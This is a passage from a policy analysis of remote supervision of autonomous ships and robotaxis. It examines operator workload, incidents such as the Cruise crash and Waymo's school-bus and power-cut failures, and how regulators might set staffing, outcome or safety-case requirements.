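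*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiment on time pressure. It tested 32 navigators and gamers in a simulated control centre for ships. Each participant intervened twice, first when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and then when they had to notice the event themselves and take over. Some had 20 seconds to act and others had 60.

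Participants performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and worse without decision-support software. This gives flag states some help in interpreting the "ample time" that operators should have under the MASS Code. Twenty seconds looks too short, but the experiment doesn't show that 60 is enough, especially on a real ship in crowded water.

The navigators did no better overall than the gamers. This is weak evidence against requiring remote operators to hold a seafarer's certificate, because a short simulated intervention tests only a small part of what a navigator knows. It leaves out talking to a pilot and planning a voyage, for example.

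The operator may also take over with a poor understanding of the situation because a colleague has explained it badly. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025) is a risk analysis, rather than an experiment, on remote control of inland vessels for the Dutch government. Two of the eleven risks it identifies are poor briefings and failed changes of control between the wheelhouse and the office ashore. It recommends set communication procedures and training for both planned and emergency handovers.

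Schipper and Hijdra were most concerned about a total loss of the data connection. They conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse, even when the vessel is steered from shore, unless it has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold its position or track.

A rule that replaced these details with a requirement for adequate situational awareness would be hard to check, because there is no single test for it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a research review, finds that objective measurement of situational awareness depends heavily on the individual and the task. A surveyor can more easily test whether an operator notices a particular fault within a stated time.

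### How many ships can one person watch?

An early European research project, MUNIN, suggested six ships per operator. The operator would spend five minutes actively checking each ship and then 30 minutes passively monitoring all of them. According to *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), the project didn't explain how it arrived at this number or test it, and marked its results as inconclusive.

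Arholm's own experiment, for a master's thesis, had 13 participants monitor one, three or six simulated vessels in four scenarios, three of which contained an incident. Participants with three or six vessels reported less awareness of the situation and a higher workload than those with one. Each group had only about four people, and all of them used the first version of a control centre's interface, so a better one might have helped. But Veitch and colleagues also found that people performed worse with three vessels than with one.

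A more recent Japanese experiment gives a more favourable impression. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026), a captain monitored four vessels in six scenarios while wearing an eye tracker and a heart sensor. The captain's mental workload was stable, and where they looked depended on how congested the water was. Murai concludes that this work requires experience of the ship and the sea area.

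However, the captain was watching replayed voyages and couldn't affect what happened. The experiment didn't test what happens when one ship needs a person's full attention while the other three keep sailing. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, quotes a question from earlier research on automated carts: if one person looks after several carts and has to take over one of them, how many additional operators do the others need? They could need as many as one each.

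Field trials haven't answered the question either. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants imagined they were responsible for ten ferries, took control of a small research vessel in a harbour when something went wrong, and talked through what they saw on the screen. This method is good for finding confusing displays, but it can't show whether one person could oversee ten ferries. The Norwegian centre that moved from one vessel per operator to a trial with three still had crews on every bridge. According to WorkBoat365, it is now working on "traffic light" displays that need little attention, which could let each operator oversee more vessels if the warnings appear at the right time.

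These results are relevant to anyone who monitors several road vehicles and must notice trouble unprompted. They are much less relevant to a robotaxi assistant who responds to requests from one car and then another, because the assistant doesn't watch the cars between requests. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time.

### Boredom and fatigue

Research on monitoring goes back to a 1950 experiment by Mackworth, which Arholm describes. People watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds, and their performance fell sharply after half an hour. Veitch and colleagues compared five minutes of passive monitoring with 30 minutes and found that monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. The results are compatible because Veitch's participants stopped at about the time when the performance of Mackworth's participants began to fall.

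Neither experiment shows how someone performs in the eleventh hour of a 12-hour shift, the length Aurora's assistants work. Hans and Adamy sorted the Las Vegas interventions by the driver's total experience, which doesn't show the effect of a long day. Schipper and Hijdra assumed that operators were not tired and had no conflicting tasks. That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it means their report is not evidence that fatigue is a minor risk.

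For now, limits on working hours have to be based on evidence from other jobs. Research on lorry drivers is a fair guide for remote drivers, who also steer continuously, but a poorer one for remote assistants, whose shifts may alternate between long waits and a rush of short questions. Experiments could test the effects of such shifts cheaply, since the companies already have the workstations and records of real requests.

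Shorter shifts would not solve every attention problem. Arholm cites a maritime study of 12 participants in which all but one of those without specific training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm. Better alarms and training might have helped them more than a break.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the safety board's preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was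 hurt.

The car had correctly stopped, but the advice caused it to do the wrong thing. The car's own checks, which companies present as the safeguard against bad advice, did not prevent this.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The assistant may have had a poor picture, too little training or too little time. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. A faster connection would probably not have helped, since the car was standing still and the signals stayed on.

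Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus, four of them before the remote assistant answered. In December, Waymo had told NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after earlier school-bus incidents, but a software update doesn't retrain remote assistants.

### Cruise's remote staff

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how little remote staff can do if the vehicle doesn't wait for them. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

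- At the moment of impact, the robotaxi's software wrongly identified a collision at the side of the car.
- After 1.78 seconds the car stopped, with the pedestrian underneath.
- After 1.83 seconds it began to pull over, dragging her along the road.
- Within five seconds, remote staff in Arizona had a live connection, but the car was already moving.
- After 8.8 seconds it stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet.

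Five seconds is a fast response, but it was too slow to stop the car from moving off. Koopman argues that the car should have required at least an override from remote staff before moving again. A rule on response times would not have helped without a rule requiring the car to wait for a response.

The investigations are in a filing by Cruise (2024). The engineering firm Exponent found that the root cause of the second movement was that the software misjudged where the collision had occurred. Notes from a company meeting the morning after the crash contain a different explanation, that remote staff had classed it as a "minor collision" and the car had therefore pulled over as designed. This is hard to believe because the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

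Remote staff may still have known more than their managers. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one remote worker saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated the company's response, couldn't verify these accounts because one person declined an interview and the other didn't reply. The investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw (Fortune, 2024).

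Cruise apparently didn't interview its remote staff, who were contractors, until 10 October. By then, its managers had met regulators without explaining that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit two weeks after the interviews. The law firm recommended treating such contractors as a valuable source of information after a crash. A rule could make operators take a statement from everyone connected to the vehicle, which would require very little effort.

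Remote assistance worked better after a later crash, in which a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. The assistant had time to help because the car stayed where it was.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

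SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

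A calculation with invented request rates shows how this can happen to a company that has plenty of staff on an ordinary day. The example fleet has 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty (about the number Waymo has disclosed). Each request takes 40 seconds, so one assistant can answer 90 an hour.

| | Ordinary hour | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle | One every two hours | Six an hour |
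| Requests from the whole fleet | 1,500 an hour | 18,000 an hour |
| Assistants needed to keep up | About 17 | 200 |
| Requests that 70 assistants can answer | 6,300 an hour | 6,300 an hour |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 11,700 requests an hour |

The backlog's growth would soon slow, because waiting cars don't send new requests. If each car sends one request for every ten minutes it drives, the queue levels off at nearly 1,900 cars, and each waits about 18 minutes for an answer that takes 40 seconds.

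The ratio in this example is one assistant to 43 vehicles throughout. That provides four times as many assistants as the work requires in the ordinary hour, but only about a third as many as it requires in the surge. The ratio is of little use in planning for a surge because staffing needs depend on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes to answer, and a power cut can change both without adding any vehicles. Random peaks tend to even out in a large fleet, but a power cut affects thousands of cars at the same time.

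Even a very strict ratio may not be enough. China's guide requires one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, or 1,000 for this fleet. On an ordinary day, fewer than 20 of them would be answering a request at any moment, and together they could handle the surge in the table. But if gridlock made the scenes harder to judge and each answer took four minutes, the company would need 1,200 officers.

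The same calculation gives a worse result for remote driving because each session takes longer. A remote driver who needs five minutes to move a car to the kerb can handle 12 cars an hour, so 70 drivers would need almost two hours to clear 1,500 stalled cars.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the demand for help. It is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and it describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment. In the illustration, halving the number of requests would help as much as hiring another 100 assistants. But the cars will make more of these decisions alone, which is safe only if the assistants' answers rarely corrected a mistake. Waymo should be able to tell from its records how often they did.

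At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told the city that it had also increased training for hotline dispatchers and started to prioritise urgent problems. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA. To judge whether the same thing could happen again, officials would need to know not only the ratio but also how many requests arrived in the worst hour, how long each took to answer, and whether the hotline had its own staff.

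## Should an oversight requirement fix a number, an outcome or a management process?

A city that wants stranded robotaxis to get timely help could prescribe a staffing ratio or a maximum link delay, limit how long a vehicle may block the road, or require the company to plan for stranded vehicles and defend the plan to an assessor. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer use that term for the last option, in which the company must plan towards a public goal but may choose how to reach it. They contrast it with rules that prescribe a technology or a level of performance.

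The table gives an invented version of each rule.

| Form | Wording | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "The operator must have one remote assistant on duty for every 20 vehicles in service, and a link delay of at most 300 milliseconds." | Staff rotas, vehicle counts, measurements of the link |
| Outcome | "No vehicle may block a traffic lane for more than five minutes." | Vehicle logs, compared with complaints and the emergency services' records |
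| Process | "The operator must identify how vehicles can become stranded, show in a safety case that help will arrive in time, and revise the case when experience contradicts it." | The safety case, the assessor's report, training records, reviews of incidents |

### How each rule fails and ages

An inspector can check the ratio in an afternoon. But the company could meet it with recruits who can't yet judge traffic at a junction, or by counting supervisors who never take a call. It could also buy a faster link and still leave passengers waiting ten minutes to reach a person. Even if the company is honest, the ratio might add little safety, because a staff large enough for an ordinary hour can be far too small during a power cut.

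The ratio would also become outdated as software improves. If each car asks for help once every two hours and an answer takes 40 seconds, one assistant working without a pause could serve 180 cars. If better software cuts the requests to one every 20 hours, the same assistant could serve 1,800, but the rule would still require one assistant for every 20 cars. The company would then save nothing on staff by making cars that need less help. *Toward Performance Based Transportation Safety Regulation* (Scribner, 2017) gives a real example of an outdated rule, the US standard on mirrors, which let carmakers add cameras and screens but not remove the mirrors. Scribner wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation, but the example doesn't depend on the institute's politics.

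The five-minute limit leaves the company free to hire assistants, station tow trucks nearby or improve the software, so it should outlast several generations of technology. Someone would still have to lower the limit once companies could meet it easily. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill with a similar aim in Congress in July 2026. Its supporters say it would set nationwide standards so that automated vehicles don't impede emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

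A company might meet the limit by making its cars more likely to move when they should wait. In 2023, the safest thing the Cruise car could have done with a pedestrian underneath it was to keep blocking the road. The rule therefore needs an exception for vehicles that stay still to protect someone, and the inspector has to judge whether the company uses it honestly.

Outcomes are also hard to measure when they are rare. Suppose a small company completes 9,000 trips without a long blockage. By a common rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trips), its true rate could still be as high as one blockage in 3,000 trips, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a company with 400,000 trips a week would have about 130 blockages a week, so an inspector would learn much more from its record. But the rule of thumb assumes that blockages happen independently, which may not be true when the traffic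 lights go out, so months of good results are weak evidence of how either company would perform on such a day.

A process rule requires operators to prepare for such a day in advance, at least on paper. Texas adopted rules of this kind in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The rules require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An inspector visiting an operations centre could start with the elements that MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, lists as supporting success: monitoring, training, communication systems, cooperation between departments and incident management. MITRE adds that the monitoring has to withstand disruptions. If a power cut disabled the dashboard along with the traffic lights, supervisors would be unable to monitor the vehicles when they most needed to.

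The obvious way to evade a process rule is to buy a good plan from a consultant and never use or update it. The rule's wording rarely goes out of date, but any software update or new district can make one of the plan's assumptions false.

### Twin-engined airliners

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe a basic choice between rules that prescribe a company's actions and rules that set a goal. In one well-documented aviation case, regulators moved from a fixed number to a mixture of methods.

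From 1953, a US rule kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. The limit made sense for piston engines, which failed fairly often. Jet engines were far more reliable, but twin-engined jets still had to take longer routes round the oceans. The Federal Aviation Administration began to approve flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985, and up to 180 in 1988. An airline had to show it had special procedures for maintenance and for deciding whether a flight could leave. The combination of aircraft and engine also needed a good reliability record, which for 180 minutes meant no more than about one engine shutdown in 50,000 engine hours.

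Twin-engined jets now fly most long ocean routes, and independent failures of both engines have never caused a crash on such a flight. In 2001 an Air Transat aircraft lost both engines over the Atlantic, but a fuel leak caused both failures, and everyone survived the landing in the Azores.

The regulators could judge the policy without waiting for a crash, because they counted shutdowns of single engines, which are rare but frequent enough to track. They extended the limit as the record improved. A robotaxi regulator could similarly count late answers and dropped connections, and let a company add vehicles as those figures fall. The comparison is limited, though, because two engines seldom fail together, whereas a power cut triggers requests for help from hundreds of cars at once. The regulator would therefore also need evidence of how the company performs during such events.

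Coglianese and Lazer find that management-based regulation can be effective too, but their cases come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. These cases make the approach plausible for remote assistance but don't show that it would work there.

### What UL 4600 asks about people

A process rule needs criteria for judging the plan. For driverless road vehicles, the most detailed public criteria for a safety case are in UL 4600, a 291-page voluntary standard from the American body UL. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety firm Edge Case Research, reduce such a case to three questions: what "safe" means, why the developer thinks the vehicle is safe, and where the data are. The standard also includes long lists of hazards so that developers don't overlook any.

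For a stranded shuttle, the main claim might be that a stopped vehicle creates no unacceptable risk. To support it, the developer could claim that the shuttle recognises that it is stuck, that other drivers can see it, and that an assistant answers within 60 seconds. The last claim depends on a person. In the third edition of the standard, UL (2023) requires developers to identify such human contributions but does not cover how to ensure that people carry them out acceptably.

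In one of UL's examples, a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before it hands over control. UL 4600 covers the fault if the car gives less warning, but not whether ten seconds is enough or whether the person is fit to drive. By the same logic, an assessor could check that the shuttle's safety case includes the 60 seconds and supports the figure with call records, but would find no criteria in UL 4600 for whether 60 seconds is soon enough. For remote driving, UL 4600 covers the vehicle's response to the remote driver's commands but not whether the whole arrangement is safe.

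UL has a reason for this. It wrote the standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and how well supervisors perform is a large subject of its own. But the standard usefully lets a developer rely on training or licences only as far as they provide objective evidence of ability, so a certificate of attendance shouldn't count for much.

In another of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the operational design domain, but unexpected snow may still make a vehicle stop in its lane. The developer argues, with evidence, that this will happen so rarely in that location that the extra risk is acceptable. The same argument could mislead if applied to power cuts, which are also rare, because one power cut can strand hundreds of vehicles at once, some of them in front of a fire engine. The harm from 500 blocked lanes may be much more than 500 times the harm from one.

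UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the assumptions in a safety case hold in service. If the case assumes an answer within 60 seconds and the logs record four-minute waits on Saturday nights, the developer has to find the cause and fix it. The standard therefore adds outcomes to a process rule, though the developer chooses which outcomes to measure.

According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and must be independent but may work for the same company. The development team's own experts make the deeper technical assessment. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, adds that nobody has to show the safety case to the public.

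A company can also leave its remote staff out of its safety case by declaring that they have no role in safety. Koopman calls the safety case for that kind of remote assistance "fundamentally broken". *Automated road transport systems* (2024), guidance from DGITM at the French transport ministry, rules out this omission by requiring a system's safety demonstration to include remote intervention if the system relies on it to operate safely. UN Regulation No. 185 also requires a safety case but does not explicitly require it to cover remote intervention.

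### The trouble with safety cases

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The review also criticised the independent adviser, a company that had approved the work without checking it properly. Both critics and defenders of safety cases can cite the Nimrod, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

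The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. She also warns of confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) discusses railways and cars, and reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

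Some engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin, in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it if it is such a big problem. A post on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no sign of a systematic difference. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements. They could also mean that the people who certify civil aircraft have the same bias and haven't noticed it.

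Hawkins accepts the criticism of current practice and proposes a different way of working, in which the developers attack each part of the argument as they write it. Take the claim that an assistant will answer every stranded shuttle within 60 seconds. An obvious challenge is that a power cut could produce hundreds of calls in the same minute. The developers could respond in several ways:

- show that the challenge is wrong, for example with results from a realistic test
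- change the design, so that a shuttle can leave the lane without advice
- give reasons for confidence in the data behind the claim, such as how the company measured its answering times
- make the claim depend on an operating measure, such as reserve staff on call, and prove later that the measure is in place
- monitor the queue in service, and restrict the fleet when it grows too long

People who didn't write the safety case then review it, and the company revises it when the system or its use changes. This is a good answer to the criticism that safety cases come too late to influence the design. It does less to address bias, because the same developers choose which challenges to take seriously. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump and leaves tests on more complex systems for future work.

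In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at the University of York, where much of the safety case method originated, call the evidence for its value "poor". They reject the objection that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible worry. They also point out that nobody has measured the benefit of most other safety work either, so safety cases should be compared with alternatives such as detailed technical rules.

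The most serious problem for remote assistance may be finding assessors with the right skills. Habli and colleagues cite earlier research on an imbalance in skills between those who develop safety cases and those who assess them. An assessor of a robotaxi service would have to understand the driving software, human attention and the mathematics of queues, and few people know all three. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any method of calculating confidence scores gives trustworthy results in practice, so asking the company for such a score would not be a reliable substitute for a skilled assessor.

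A weak assessment is harder to notice when it is secret. Steinzor objects in *Lessons from the North Sea* that British offshore safety cases, typically several hundred pages long, are strictly confidential. AAMVA, the vehicle registrars' association, has proposed public summaries for driverless vehicles. These could state the answering time assumed in a safety case without revealing trade secrets.

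Defenders of safety cases can cite the public inquiry that led Britain to rely on them offshore. The inquiry, under Lord Cullen, recommended them after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Wilkinson, in a reply to Leveson, stresses that the recommendation came from a careful inquiry and was not a favour to industry, and that "prescription alone could not have done the job". Wilkinson describes safety cases as adding to the regulator's tools rather than replacing prescription. The International Maritime Organization's goal-based code for autonomous ships likewise supplements older, more detailed rules.

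### Wansley's alternative

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, proposes testing an operation instead of relying mainly on its documents. In *Backroom Drivers* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, 2026), Wansley calls everyone who remotely helps a driverless vehicle a "remote facilitator" and considers the role safety-critical, whether the person steers or only advises. The article identifies the risks as poor connections, surges in requests, misunderstood scenes and fatigue. Wansley argues that regulators should expose unreasonable risks before they cause harm, while letting companies decide how to manage them. The article proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

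The auditors Waymo hired in 2025 checked its practices against an industry document. An adversarial auditor could instead start from the ways remote help might fail, and might send assistants ambiguous pictures of school buses, arrive near the end of a night shift, or look for calls the company had left out of its averages. This would counter confirmation bias, because the auditor's task is to find what is wrong. Such an audit would still take skill, and an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason not to search thoroughly.

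A drill that simulates the surge would measure how long a centre takes to clear it. A centre with 70 assistants who take 40 seconds per answer should clear 1,500 simultaneous requests in about 14 minutes. If the drill takes half an hour, the company's assumptions are wrong, and the regulator has found this out without any ambulances being blocked. Companies could prepare for an announced drill by calling in extra staff, so some drills should be unannounced. Drills should also run on separate workstations or during a quiet hour, since occupying the assistants could strand real passengers.

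Geofencing means drawing a virtual boundary on the vehicles' map. The boundary could keep driverless cars away from a fire, which reduces the need for remote help instead of adding staff to supply it. It does nothing for cars already inside, and cars that have lost their connection may never receive it. It is also in tension with Walker Smith and Wansley's (2026) proposal that regulators make robotaxi companies maintain a fleet sufficient for emergencies. If residents without cars depend on robotaxis to leave a threatened district, a boundary that keeps every robotaxi out could trap them, so officials would need to be able to let some in.

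### Why not simply set minimum numbers?

Wansley's approach would need capable auditors and well-designed drills. Uniform numbers need much less and apply equally to careful and careless companies, and a small town can check compliance with them without reading a safety case. They are strongest where experiments support them, as with delay in remote driving. According to SAAM, the Swiss association for autonomous mobility, the Swiss roads office has published a study of minimum requirements for remote driving that covers tolerable network delay, false-alarm filtering and operators' skills. Australia, by contrast, has moved away from prescriptive rules on remote driving. Earlier proposals included a power to make such rules, but the National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024) suggested more targeted measures.

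The numbers proposed for remote assistance tend to measure the wrong thing. Senator Markey's office calls overseas assistance a "risky practice", partly because the assistant is farther from the vehicle, but a limit on delay would address that worry more directly than a rule on location. A minimum driving licence is easier to defend, because it costs little and won't soon become obsolete. A fixed staffing ratio is harder to justify. It would be better to set the longest acceptable wait during a drill of a stated size, because a company with better cars could then employ fewer people.

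### The case for leaving it to liability

The case for liability is that officials don't have to know the right staffing level. A company that pays for the harm its stranded cars cause has a reason to find that level itself and to revise it whenever the technology changes.

That works only if the law makes the company pay. An employer is usually liable when an employee drives negligently. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, Gallun explains that laws defining the automated system as the "driver" complicate this and leave the legal status of remote assistance unclear. Koopman argues that manufacturers have campaigned for state laws that place responsibility on owners, fleet operators or even the computer. A robotaxi company that runs its own fleet might still have to pay as the operator, but a manufacturer that sells vehicles to others might not. Legislatures could fix this by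 stating who is liable for a remote assistant's mistakes.

A clearer law would help someone hit by a car that was given bad advice, but it would do less for people harmed by blocked roads. A patient whose ambulance arrives late would have to prove that the delay, not the illness, caused the harm. Drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi for ten minutes each lose too little to sue over, even if their combined loss is several working days.
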